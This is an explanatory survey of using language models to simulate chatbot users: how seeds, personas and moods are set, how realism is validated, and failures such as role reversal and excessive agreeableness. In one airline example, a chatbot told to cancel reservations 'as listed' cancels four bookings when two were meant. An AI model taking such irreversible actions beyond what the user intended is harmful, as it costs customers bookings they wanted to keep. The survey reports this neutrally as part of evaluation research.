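# Simulating chatbot users with language models and checking the result against human judgment

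## Why language models are used to play the user

User simulation means testing an interactive system with an artificial user instead of a person. The artificial user reads the system's output and replies as a person might until the conversation ends. To test chatbots, developers and researchers now often use a large language model, the same kind of program that runs the chatbot, and instruct it to write as a particular person would.

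A chatbot needs such a partner because many of its faults show only after several exchanges. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a beginner who wants an inventory tracker in Excel. Over the next messages, the beginner asks for barcode scanning, a link to a payment system, synchronisation across several locations and demand forecasts, and finally for a timeline to build all of it within a couple of months. A good chatbot should notice that the tracker has grown into an enterprise software project and reject the timeline. A single message can't test for this, so someone has to write the messages in between, each in reply to what the chatbot has just said.

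### Live people and recorded conversations

Recruited people are the best at playing the user, but they are expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 crowdworkers $20 an hour to work through a maths problem or write a document with one of nine chatbots. The 909 conversations lasted more than 20 minutes each and cost about $10,000, or roughly $11 apiece. Simulated users cost less than 3% as much.

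People also judge chatbots differently from one another, and one person's judgment can change within a week. When two of the crowdworkers had used the same chatbot for the same document topic, they rated the interaction differently in 78.5% of cases, and by more than one point out of ten in 41.9%. This variation can easily hide a modest difference between two chatbots. A developer also can't test an improved version on the same people, because they have learned from the first round. Balog and Zhai (2023), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, point out that each new round therefore needs new participants, which makes the rounds hard to compare. Companies with a running service can test on live traffic instead, but they then have little control over who takes part, and they risk annoying customers with a bad version.

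Testing a chatbot on recorded conversations is cheap and perfectly repeatable, but the user's messages stay fixed when the new chatbot answers differently. Suppose a recorded user wrote "the second one, please" after an old chatbot had offered two hotels. If the new chatbot asks for travel dates instead, the next line in the recording is still "the second one, please". Testers usually avoid this mismatch by keeping the old chatbot's replies in the history, so the new chatbot is always continuing a conversation it did not have. *One Battle After Another* (2025) grants that this keeps comparisons controlled, but objects that a chatbot's earlier replies shape where a real conversation goes. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) provides evidence for this objection. It tested systems that answer a series of related questions with live people, and found that scores computed on recorded histories did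 not reflect how the systems performed in those live conversations.

A simulated user reacts to the chatbot, and a tester can put it in the same situation as often as necessary. Balog and Zhai warn, however, that a later version of the language model may behave differently, which limits this repeatability. A more serious drawback is that the model makes the choices a person would have made. Chen and colleagues note that, depending on its habits, a simulator can nudge a chatbot to ask for clarification or let it carry on from a false premise.

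### From dialogue acts to prompted models

Artificial users are much older than present-day chatbots. The early ones used dialogue acts, labels for what an utterance does, such as *inform(area = central)* or *request(phone)*. Balog and Zhai trace them back to a 1997 model that chose the user's next act from the system's last act alone. The model gave the simulated user no goal, and the conversations were unrealistic. Even with a more constrained successor, a conversation could go on forever, with the simulated user changing its answer each time the system repeated a question.

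*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) gives the simulated user a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the centre) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack of dialogue acts still to perform, with one *inform* for each constraint, one *request* for each missing fact and a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn the simulator takes one or more acts off the top as the user's move, and the system's reply then pushes new acts onto the stack. In the paper's example, the user asks for a bar that serves beer, and the system proposes a wine bar and asks about price. The simulator puts a correction about the beer on top of the stack and "cheap" beneath it, so the user first insists on beer and mentions the price a turn later. The simulator was meant more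 for training than for testing, and a statistical dialogue system practised on tens of thousands of these conversations before 40 people tried it. Later writers often classify the design as rule-based. Balog and Zhai consider that a mistake, because the probabilities that govern the agenda can come from data as well as from hand-written rules.

Neural networks later took over choosing the dialogue act in some simulators and wording the message in others. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) used an agenda to pick the act and a neural generator to phrase it, while other systems learned to write the user's message directly from past dialogues. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) judged agendas unworkable for complex tasks that have no explicit agenda. Learned simulators needed suitable training dialogues and had trouble staying consistent.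 Both approaches are poorly suited to casual chat, such as a conversation about a bad day at work.

Prompted language models need only a written description of the person and the situation. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) counts them as the current generation of simulators, after the agenda-based and neural ones. They are harder to control than those earlier simulators. Balog and Zhai report that the models' output is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that a language model tends to have more knowledge than the person it plays, so a tester may end up simulating a "superuser". To regain control, some recent designs reuse part of the earlier approach. In TurnFlow, one language model interprets the chatbot's reply, a fixed set of rules determines how the user responds, and a language model then puts that response into words.

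### The roles in one conversation

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025), a project that generates conversations between simulated users and chatbots in six languages, includes a French example in which most of the roles are visible. A man who has just spilled coffee on his keyboard growls and asks for tutorials on cleaning it without breaking everything. The chatbot sympathises and tells him to remove as much coffee as he can with a spatula or a bread knife, then use isopropyl alcohol or lukewarm water with a little soap. He thanks it and hopes the keyboard will survive. After they exchange some encouragement, he says that things look better, but that he is not sure he got everything out and finds it a bit stressful. The chatbot suggests continuing with the spatula or a cotton bud and letting each key dry for a few hours. He agrees, and hopes the keyboard will not stop working in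 the middle of a coding session.

The man is a *simulated user*, a character played by a language model in this one conversation. The model that writes the human side is called the *user model*, here Google's Gemma 3, and each of the man's five messages is a *user turn*. The model worked from a *seed context*, which specified a scene in which someone drops something, annoyance as the *affective state*, a persona (a mid-level Python developer with no experience of Java), a gender and a language. The seed context does not mention coffee or a keyboard, so the model must have added those details.

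The *target chatbot*, the system under test, was a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It received the messages but not the scene or the persona. Dou and colleagues regard this imbalance as essential to any such test, since a chatbot that already had all of the user's information could finish the task without a conversation.

Two more language models checked the exchange without taking part in it. A *user judge*, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reviewed each user turn before it entered the conversation and could send it back for another attempt. After the conversation ended, a *dialogue evaluator*, GPT-4.1, assessed the chatbot's replies. Finally, a *human annotator* read the whole conversation, objected that a bread knife or spatula is not a sensible suggestion for a coffee spill, and gave the chatbot 3 out of 5. In a separate task, MEDAL's annotators rated how human the user turns sounded. The two ratings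 are independent, so an annotator can find the developer convincing and still think the advice he receives is poor.

The simulated developer never questioned the bread knife. Mendonça and colleagues list this tendency not to object among the limitations of their method. Language models are built to be cooperative, so one that plays a user will seldom point out the chatbot's failings, and the evaluator loses the clue a complaint would have given. A real developer might not have questioned the knife either, but if he had laughed at it, the chatbot would have faced a different and probably harder conversation.

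### MEDAL in outline

Mendonça and Trancoso work at INESC-ID and the University of Lisbon, and Lavie works at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Phrase. They first posted MEDAL in May 2025, and the published version, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2026), came out in March 2026 with the EACL conference on computational linguistics. They wanted a better test for dialogue evaluators because existing tests relied on outdated chatbot replies and were mostly in English. In the generation stage, they combined 400 scenes, two user models and six languages to produce 4,800 opening messages. They sent each opening to eight target chatbots, which produced 38,400 conversations, and an automatic filter removed 6.44% of these. In the labelling stage, GPT-4.1 checked every remaining conversation for eight kinds of fault, including incoherence, lack of empathy and false facts, and gave an overall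 score. In the benchmark stage, human annotators did the same for 600 selected conversations, 100 per language, and the team used their answers to test six language models as evaluators. All the models involved date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are of little use for choosing a chatbot today, but any language model can take any of the roles in the procedure.

### Three questions for a validation

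Any result obtained with a simulated user relies on that user being a fair substitute for a person. Researchers check this in different ways, and the checks measure different things.

Researchers check simulated users in three ways. To test whether the turns look human, annotators rate the human-likeness of a user turn or a conversation, or they see a real and a simulated user and say which is which (a discrimination test). To test whether the conversations resemble real ones as a set, researchers compare how often simulated and real users complain, make spelling mistakes or reveal something about themselves (a population comparison). Researchers also test the simulation's outcome validity, which is whether the chatbot gets the same score from simulated users as from real ones. Balog and Zhai treat this last test as the ultimate one, but they add that it often suffices for simulated users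 to rank several chatbots correctly, even if the scores are off.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A shop has a chatbot that handles returns. It copes with customers who complain and with customers who forget to give their order number, but it fails whenever someone does both. Of 100 real customers, 40 do both and 60 do neither. The shop tries two simulators, each with 100 simulated customers.

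| | Complain | Omit order number | Do both | Returns resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Polite simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Mixed simulator | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

Every customer from the polite simulator writes like one of the 60 easy-going real ones, so annotators who read the conversations one at a time have no reason to doubt that the turns are human. But the conversations are clearly unrealistic as a set, because nobody ever complains. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, suspect a similar problem in their own simulated support chats, which may each seem plausible to a reader but fail to represent real conversations as a collection.

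The mixed simulator corrects the frequencies, so complaints and missing order numbers are exactly as common as in reality, and a population comparison that counts each behaviour separately shows no difference. But no simulated customer both complains and lacks an order number, which is the combination the chatbot fails on. The chatbot therefore still scores 100, when it would score 60 with real customers. Counting pairs of behaviours would reveal this gap, but not one that depends on three behaviours or on their order.

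A matching score does not show that the simulated conversations were realistic. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, complain that evaluations with simulated users often check only whether the scores agree (concurrent validity), and not whether the conversations reflect real ones (content validity). Suppose that 40 of the shop's simulated customers wrote messages too garbled for the chatbot to follow. The chatbot would score 60, the same as with real customers, even though its failures with real customers came from complaints with a missing order number. If the developers then taught it to handle those complaints, its score with real customers would rise to 100, but its score with the simulated ones would stay at 60.

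In current tests, simulators both write the user's turns and rate the chatbot afterwards, two jobs that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats separately. If the final score differs from the one people give, the simulated user may have behaved unlike a person, or it may have behaved realistically enough but rated the chatbot too highly. Telling these apart requires people to hold the same conversations and fill in the same questionnaire.

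## Giving the simulated user a scene, a persona and a mood

When Mendonça and colleagues first generated casual conversations for MEDAL, the simulated users were overwhelmingly excited and happy. The team then drew most parts of the seed context at random to make the variety depend less on the model's tendencies.

One of their English seeds, with its parts separated, looks like this:

- Scene: "PersonX is made aware. Now PersonX wants to find out more."
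- Affective state: "PersonX is sad."
- Persona: a book editor who wants to publish a comprehensive guide to religious studies
- Gender: female
- Language and culture: English

### The scene and the mood

The scene comes from Atomic10x, a collection of commonsense knowledge that researchers generated with a language model. Each entry contains two events and the relation between them, which a template turns into short English sentences. In the editor's entry, a person learns of something and then wants to find out more. The entry doesn't specify what the person has learned, so the user model has to invent it. Such a vague scene can suit almost any character in any country. But unlike the customer in an agenda-based simulator, the editor has no list of facts to obtain, so nobody can check afterwards whether she got the information she wanted.

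Some entries already contain an emotion, often as the person's reaction to the first event. The team looks for one by matching the scene against a list of emotion words. If it finds none, it draws an affective state from a second list, which follows psychologist James Russell's 1980 circumplex model. The model places emotions on two axes, valence (how pleasant an emotion feels) and arousal (how much energy goes with it).

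| | Low arousal | High arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | calm | excited |
| Unpleasant | sad | annoyed |

Almost all the conversations in the first trials fell in the pleasant half of this table. Mendonça and colleagues therefore listed the same number of states for each quadrant, so half of the randomly drawn moods should be unpleasant. Within each quadrant they preferred lower-arousal states because they believe emotions are less intense in written exchanges.

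Equal sampling ensures that a chatbot is tested with every sort of mood, but it doesn't reproduce how often those moods occur. Real users are probably not sad as often as they are excited, and the scenes that came with their own emotion follow the distribution in Atomic10x. To predict a chatbot's average score with real users, a developer would have to reweight the conversations by how common each mood is among them.

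The chosen mood stays in the prompt for the whole conversation. Some other designs, including one in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), update the simulated user's state after each exchange.

### The persona, the gender and the language

The personas come from the public part of Persona Hub, a collection of a billion short character descriptions derived automatically from web data. Most personas in MEDAL's examples combine an occupation with an interest or skill, but they vary in how much they reveal about what the person knows. The Python developer with the wet keyboard has no experience of Java, but the editor's persona doesn't indicate whether she is an expert on religion or a beginner. Liu and colleagues compare generic with informed personas and treat personal background and domain knowledge as separate dimensions of realism.

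Persona Hub's descriptions are gender-neutral, which causes a problem in languages with grammatical gender. A tired French speaker has to write *fatigué* or *fatiguée*, so the simulated user needs a gender. Taking it from the scenes would skew the users towards men. When Mendonça and colleagues analysed Atomic10x with simple rules, they found that 54% of the scenes were about men and 46% were neutral. They kept only the neutral scenes, randomly labelled each user male or female, and instructed the user model to use the label only if the language required it.

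The scene and the instructions stay in English whatever the target language is. The user model plays someone from a particular country, writes directly in that country's language and may adapt the scene. Mendonça and colleagues give an example, which they say they cherry-picked, of a conversation about funk that turned to the *funk carioca* of Rio de Janeiro in Portuguese and to the American music of the 1960s in English. In the seeds they print, the field for language and culture contains only a word such as "English" or "Chinese", which doesn't specify whether a Portuguese speaker lives in Brazil or Portugal.

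### From the seed to the first message

From the editor's seed, Gemma 3 wrote a message in which the editor says she has just read an article about the falling number of people who identify with organised religion, and asks whether the chatbot has recent data on global religious trends. The scene supplied the discovery and the wish to know more, and the persona supplied the subject. Her sadness hardly shows until her next message, in which she calls the trend "a little disheartening". Her gender doesn't show, since English doesn't require it to here. The user model can express any of the cues, and it usually starts with the scene. A tester who wants to know how a chatbot treats sad people therefore can't just select the conversations with "sad" in the seed, because some of those users may never sound sad.

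Random draws can also pair a scene with a persona that fits it badly. In a Chinese example, the scene is about getting a driver's licence and the persona is a lawyer who wants a cocktail. The chatbot congratulates her on the licence, asks whether she has a favourite bar or restaurant, and then recommends two bars. When she asks about drinks, it suggests a house cocktail or a mojito. GPT-4.1 gave the chatbot 2 out of 5, with the explanation that encouraging a new driver to drink, without any safety reminder, could seem to condone drunk driving. A lawyer may well celebrate passing her driving test with a drink, but the hazard here came from the chance pairing of two unrelated lines in the seed, not from a deliberate safety test. Choosing a persona to fit each scene would prevent such mismatches, but it would also remove some unusual combinations that a chatbot ought to handle.

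MEDAL generates the first message in a separate step with its own prompt, because the opening tends to set the topic and tone of the conversation. The message must be one or two short sentences that draw on the scene without repeating it. It must start with the topic rather than a greeting, since greetings are much alike. The user model may not address the chatbot as if it had a body, a family or a past, because in real use such messages tend to provoke a stock reply that begins "As an AI". MEDAL also sets the sampling temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to 1.5 for the opening and 0.9 for later turns. These rules produce varied and usable openings, but they leave out conversations in which users write "hi" or ask the chatbot about its feelings, as real people do.

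All eight target chatbots receive the same opening, so none can score better by getting an easier start. The conversations diverge after the first reply, when the user model starts responding to what each chatbot said. Each of the 400 scenes appears in 96 of the 38,400 conversations, once for every combination of user model, language and chatbot. The dataset is large enough to compare chatbots and languages in detail, but the number of distinct situations is closer to 400 than to 38,400.

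Another common fault, when the seed contains a task, is that the simulated user reveals too much of it in the opening message. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) measured how much of a task users reveal at each turn, in conversations of at most six turns. Real users revealed 56% of it in their first message. Two prompted models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, revealed much more in theirs and later repeated themselves more often than real users did.

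The way a seed presents its facts may contribute to this. *MUSE* (2026), a project on simulating Chinese users, describes a lawyer who wants scripts for promotional videos and once helped a friend recover 20,000 yuan in unpaid wages. The lawyer's first profile listed the wage case as background, and the researchers expected a simulator to mention it immediately. Their revised profile marks the case as hidden and divides the conversation into five stages. MEDAL's seeds have less of this problem because they contain so few facts.

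### Writing in the language or translating from English

Earlier multilingual dialogue collections were often translated from English, and Mendonça and colleagues criticise these translations for keeping the original names, places and events. To compare translation with generating conversations directly in the target language, they took English conversations between Gemma 3 as the user and Aya Expanse 32B as the chatbot, and had GPT-4.1 translate them. They paired each translation with a conversation that the same two models had generated in the target language from the same seed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose the more natural and culturally appropriate version. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a version won only if Gemini chose it both times. The directly generated conversations did better in most languages, but in Spanish the translations were often about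 as good.

No person took part in this comparison. If Gemini tends to rate the wording of Google's own models more highly, that would have helped the native versions, because GPT-4.1 had rewritten all of Gemma's messages in the translated versions. Gemini also gave a single verdict on naturalness and culture together, so a win could mean that the French was more natural or that the conversation fit French culture better. The result supports generating conversations directly in the target language, but native speakers would have to confirm it. Mendonça and colleagues warn that language models represent some cultures better than others and may fall back on stereotypes when inventing local detail.

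### Profiles from real conversations

A seed can also be based on a real chatbot user. *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) extracts a profile from a recorded dialogue and has a simulator reconstruct the user's side from that profile. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, did something similar on a larger scale with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and language models. They filtered 3.2 million conversations down to 21,637 in English with at least three substantial turns, then used GPT-4o to turn each user's history into a profile, producing 7,275 profiles.

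Each profile contains up to 15 commands, with examples from the user's own messages. One command, to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, comes with the example "hmm i think the older people". The examples show how strong each habit should be. Zhu and colleagues report that commands without examples can turn the person into a caricature. Where possible, they also add an age, an education level and other personal details, some of which they infer from the conversation. In a check against known answers, 64% of these inferences were correct overall, but only 56% of those about age were.

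The effect of a profile is clearest with a student who wrote "can u list three things that the government does". Given only the task, GPT-4o opened with "Hi there!" and a polished sentence about wanting to understand the roles of government. When it also had the profile, it wrote "hey can u tell me 3 things the government does".

To measure this, Zhu and colleagues recreated 600 real conversations with and without profiles. GPT-4o judged whether each simulated user matched the real one on five aspects. The profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Both averages are raised by one aspect, technical knowledge, which matched in 93% of cases with or without profiles. On the other four aspects (personality, writing style, how users share information, and pacing), the average rose from about 7% to 33%, a large improvement, though two out of three judgments still found no match.

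Even this improvement may be partly an artefact. Zhu and colleagues removed any example that came from the conversation under test, but they kept the profile's commands. In 530 of the 600 cases, the profile was based partly on that conversation, so the commands could still describe habits that GPT-4o had picked out from the conversation it was meant to recreate. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles, played both sides of the conversation and judged the result.

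### Moods that models overact

Zhu and colleagues also examined the effect of writing a mood into the prompt. They used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, where the instructions for some customers include lines such as "You are extremely distraught". With this instruction, Meta's Llama 3 70B added stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. They call the exaggerated response *directive amplification*.

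GPT-4o then removed the instructions about tone and emotion from every task. Llama's rate of acted-out gestures fell from 8.6% to 0.9%. GPT-5-mini had responded to those instructions with longer messages and more words of frustration. Without them, its average message shrank from 1,218 characters to 514, and its rate of frustrated words dropped from 16.7% to 2.1%. As a user model, GPT-4o hardly changed on either measure. The same word in a seed can therefore produce a weeping customer with one user model and a composed one with another, which makes scores from different user models hard to compare.

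The instructions also made the shop tasks harder. Removing them raised the chatbot's average success rate on those tasks from 61.4% to 68.4% across six user models, but barely changed it on the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues see the original difficulty as artificial. But overacting can't explain the largest rise, from 60.5% to 77.2%, because it came with GPT-4o as the user, and that model had shown almost no theatrical behaviour. A simulated user told to be insistent keeps pressing for a refund, even if it stays calm, and is easier to deal with once the instruction is removed. Some real customers do insist, so the harder test isn't necessarily less realistic.

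MEDAL's affective states are also hand-written instructions, though each is only about a word long. The developer who growls about his keyboard may be slightly overacted, but the sad editor, generated by the same user model, is very restrained. Two conversations are too few to tell whether overacting is common in MEDAL.

### Emotions that need evidence

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, start from the transcript and allow a profile to contain negative emotions only if the transcript supports them. Their method, CUE, begins with what they call a persona manual. For each real conversation, four language models write what they would have said in the user's place at selected points, and a search retrieves five conversations by other people. GPT-5.4 Mini then proposes up to fifteen commands: five on how the user differs from the language models, five on how the user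 differs from other people, and five on writing style. Every command must cite specific turns where the user shows the behaviour.

Automatic checks then accept or reject the manual. A command fails if it attributes frustration, anger or disappointment to a user who wrote only things like "ok", "thanks" and "that's fine". Other checks reject commands that mention products or account details, since these belong to the task, not the person. A rejected manual goes back with the reason for rejection, for at most three attempts in total.

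One of the checks may distort the mix of users. A manual needs at least two distinctive behaviours, such as impatience, pushback, small talk or answering a question late, and it fails if three or more of the personal commands are generic, like being polite or calm. This keeps the profiles from sounding alike, but a customer who was polite, calm and unremarkable may never get an accepted manual. Such customers are probably common, and CUE learns only from conversations whose manuals passed.

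Kantharuban and Mueller trained a small model on the accepted manuals. It compresses a conversation into a vector of 1,024 numbers and turns the vector into commands. The vector can come from a real user's conversation or be sampled to represent a user who never existed. The user model receives the commands and eight example messages from similar conversations.

### Whether the cues change anything

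Researchers can test directly what a cue contributes with an ablation, removing that cue and keeping everything else the same. MEDAL reports no ablation for the scene, the persona, the mood or the gender. It relies on earlier research, which found that conversations with detailed context were more specific and interesting than those without. It is plausible that the sampled moods corrected the excess cheerfulness, but MEDAL doesn't measure this effect or report how many of the finished conversations sound happy, sad or annoyed.

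The best evidence on moods comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found that removing the τ-bench instructions clearly changed how some models wrote. Kantharuban and Mueller tested whole profiles by giving each simulated user the profile of someone else who had dealt with the same kind of business. A model judge's score for similarity to the real user fell from 0.38 to 0.21, and a measure of authorship style fell from 0.27 to 0.20, so the user model must have been acting on details of the individual profile.

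The evidence on demographic labels is weak. On the shop tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that, for four of six user models, the chatbot succeeded more often with profiles of highly educated people than with those of less educated people. But the profiles also differed in writing style, and the researchers suspect that formal writing made the difference. Results also varied by chance. When profiles were randomly assigned to the airline tasks three times, the chatbot's success rate with a typical user model varied by 8 percentage points between runs. That is more than the average drop from adding real profiles, which was 3.2 points on the airline tasks and 3.5 on the shop tasks.

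A persona can change the conversation without making the test more accurate. Kantharuban and Mueller compared simulated users with 483 sessions between real people and a customer-service chatbot based on GPT-5.2. The chatbot succeeded in 61% of the human sessions. The table shows by how many percentage points its success rate with simulated users differed from that figure, both when each simulated user had a profile from the corresponding human session and when it had no persona.

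| User model | No persona | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 32 | 12 |

CUE improved the match with the human result with Gemini, made no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini and worsened it with Llama. The RealUserSim profiles never helped, but they were tested without the example messages that Zhu and colleagues consider essential. CUE kept its examples, which came from other people's conversations. Profiles did better in maths tutoring and document writing, where Dou and colleagues found that simulated users with profiles of background and message style agreed closely with human judgments.

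Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that a persona can make the simulated user more lifelike but also change how cooperative the user is or how hard the task is. For example, in an airline task from Zhu and colleagues, the customer wants to cancel two bookings. Without a persona, the simulated user gave both booking codes and asked the chatbot not to change anything for the other passengers. With the profile of a terse writer, it told the chatbot to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the chatbot cancelled four bookings.

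## Generating the user's messages and choosing the model that writes them

After the opening message, MEDAL's user model writes every turn from a new prompt, which contains the seed context and the conversation so far. If the user judge has just rejected an attempt, the prompt also includes that attempt and the judge's reason. The target chatbot doesn't see the seed context, so in the coffee example it couldn't learn that the man writes code until his last message, when he mentioned a coding session.

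### MEDAL's rules for later turns

The prompt asks for one or two short sentences in everyday language. The user model must not admit to being an AI, repeat earlier content or leave in a placeholder such as "PersonY". It must also avoid giving every message the same structure, such as thanks followed by a question. When the conversation reaches a natural end, the user model outputs a fixed signal to stop it.

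The prompt also includes a warning to the user model not to let the conversation drag on, but this seems to have had little effect. Mendonça and colleagues capped conversations at ten messages, counting both sides, to save money. The average was 9.12 messages, so most conversations must have reached the cap or stopped just short of it. The chatbot's instructions to ask questions and introduce new topics probably contributed, because they give a polite user little reason to leave.

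MEDAL generates the user's opening message at a temperature of 1.5 and later messages at 0.9. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling them to add up to 1. If one word is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is about 2.5 times as likely at 1.5 and 4.7 times as likely at 0.9. For openings, MEDAL also penalises words that the message already contains. For later messages, it allows only the most likely words that together account for 95% of the probability. An unusual message is riskier later in the conversation because it may not fit what the chatbot has just said.

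### One writer or two

Some projects have a single language model write both sides of a conversation. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared this method with one in which two models each play a character and have only that character's goals and secrets. They used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both weak by today's standards. In one type of scene, a seller and a buyer haggle, each with a private target price. The single model reached a deal in 94% of these conversations and the two separate models in 30%. In another type, two strangers at a party try to find a mutual friend. The single model had both lists of friends, and the mutual friend's name came up on average 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for the separate models.

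Zhou and colleagues also tried two models that could see each other's secrets. These models did about as well as the single writer in the search for a friend, so the extra knowledge explains the single writer's success there. They did worse in the haggling, which suggests that a single writer also tends to steer a story towards agreement. Human raters nevertheless found the single writer's conversations more natural, probably because the separate models were so wordy.

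MEDAL needs two models because the target chatbot has to write its own replies. But the user model can still learn a bias toward agreement from training conversations in which one model wrote both sides. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on such conversations and then had it play one character at a time, the share of conversations that ended in a deal rose from 30% to 93%. Anyone who trains a user model this way may get a simulated user that agrees to almost anything.

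### Typical failures

The most disruptive failure is role reversal, in which the simulated user begins to advise, reassure or offer help, leaving the conversation with two assistants and no user. In an early trial, Mendonça and colleagues found this fault as well as users who wrote in the wrong language, so they had GPT-4.1 search the finished conversations for both and discard the affected ones. MEDAL's filter removed 6.44% of the conversations this way, even though the user judge had already checked every turn. Mendonça and colleagues don't report how many had each fault.

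*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tests simulated users for role reversal. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The user model fails if it names one or two of the options. GPT-4o failed in 61% of 2,000 trials, and GPT-4o-mini, MEDAL's second user model, failed in 20%. The test probably overstates the problem, because a real person might also guess, and the paper gives no figure for people. Still, the gap between the two models is large enough to matter when choosing one.

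Long and tidy messages are more common and harder to notice. MEDAL's user turns average 23.4 words in the five languages with Latin script, despite the instruction to be brief. The average message has 11.3 words in DailyDialog and 14.2 in PersonaChat, two older collections of conversations between people, though people may write differently to a chatbot. The tidiness shows up in a test by Naous and colleagues, who ran opening messages through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Real users' messages scored 90% on average for human authorship, while those from prompted models averaged between 0% and 3%.

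Repeated sentence patterns are visible only across several turns. In one of MEDAL's Portuguese conversations, about a scam, GPT-4o-mini began two of the user's messages with "É verdade" ("That's true"), an opening that is unremarkable in either message alone.

Constant cooperation is even harder to spot, because each agreeable message is plausible on its own. In another test by Naous and colleagues, the simulated user asks a factual question, such as who sang a certain song, and the chatbot suggests talking about something else. When GPT-4o played the user, it failed to insist on its question in 29% of cases. Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their simulated user to be collaborative, and mention this as one possible reason why GPT-4.1 didn't give any MEDAL conversation the lowest score.

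### Assistant habits

The usual explanation for these failures is that the user model is itself a trained assistant. It was rewarded for complete, polite and helpful answers, and prompting it to play a user doesn't remove those habits. Naous and colleagues found support for this when they trained models to write user messages. Those trained from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to assist anyone, predicted real users' messages better than those trained from an assistant.

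They also conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, partly because GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini at keeping to the user's role and question. Later results fit this less well. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* compared six prompted assistants and found that GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong one, was the most convincing, though about 90% of its conversations still failed to fool any of three detectors.

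In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the habit in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They gave Qwen 3.5 9B 720 real conversations and had it reflect on each one twice, first as the user and then as the assistant. They recorded the activations at the start of each reflection and subtracted those for the assistant role from those for the user role. Both reflections are on the same conversation, so the topic largely cancels out. The average difference is a direction they call the user role vector. It points away from most of the 20 assistant traits they examined, including cooperative and accommodating. The opposition is weak, but it supports the idea that the two roles make the model behave differently.

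### Steering towards the user's role

The vector can also change what the model writes. At one layer of the network, Jeong and colleagues replace each activation h with

h + α · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where v is the user role vector, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and α sets the strength. For a request about flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model listed the manual, the parts, the tools and each step. With steering it wrote "I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture" and asked for guidance.

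Steering makes the simulated user more likely to give up, but it doesn't improve the timing. Jeong and colleagues showed the model 735 real conversations in which the person had left after the eighth turn, and asked it after each turn whether the user would leave. At the greatest steering strength they used, 0.3, the model predicted that the user would leave in 67% of conversations, up from 48% without steering. It picked the correct turn in only 4.4% of them, the same as without steering.

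In maths tutoring, strong steering made the simulated students struggle too much. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages, compared with 39.4% for the unsteered model and 57.2% with the strongest steering. Steering also raised the rate of mistakes from 12.7% to 24.7%, further from the real students' 9.7%. But the rate of misunderstandings became more realistic, rising from 3.6% to 18.9%, close to the real 21.5%. Overall similarity to the real students rose only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. A prompt containing the student's profile and typical message length reached 3.50 without steering, although such a prompt reveals a lot about the student being imitated. Adding steering to a profile of writing style lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20, because the traits of users in general began to obscure those of the particular student.

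The vector may be more useful for diagnosis. Without steering, conversations with stronger activation along the vector were more similar to real ones (a correlation of 0.43). Activation also fell as conversations went on, so Jeong and colleagues could see the model drift away from the user's role.

### Training on real users' messages

Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-8b, to act as a user instead of correcting an assistant. They took 343,951 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each person wanted. They then trained a base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to predict each user message from that summary and the conversation so far. They also trained it to output an end signal after the chatbot's final reply, so that it learned when people leave.

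Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real users' messages. It is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each of the N words or word pieces in those messages. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options. On conversations from a different collection, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for the assistant version of the same Llama model. UserLM-8b also passed the role-reversal test in 94% of trials, and Pangram gave its openings an average score of 80% for human authorship. It matched real users' decisions about when to stop far better than GPT-4o did. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false endings, was 63.5 out of 100, compared with 1.4 for GPT-4o.

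Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o. The chatbot scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic. But UserLM-8b conveyed only 76.7% of the necessary information, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o, and it added demands of its own much more often. Missing information makes a task harder to solve, so some of the 17-point drop may be due to flaws in the simulator. Real users leave things out too, and these scores alone don't show how much omission is realistic.

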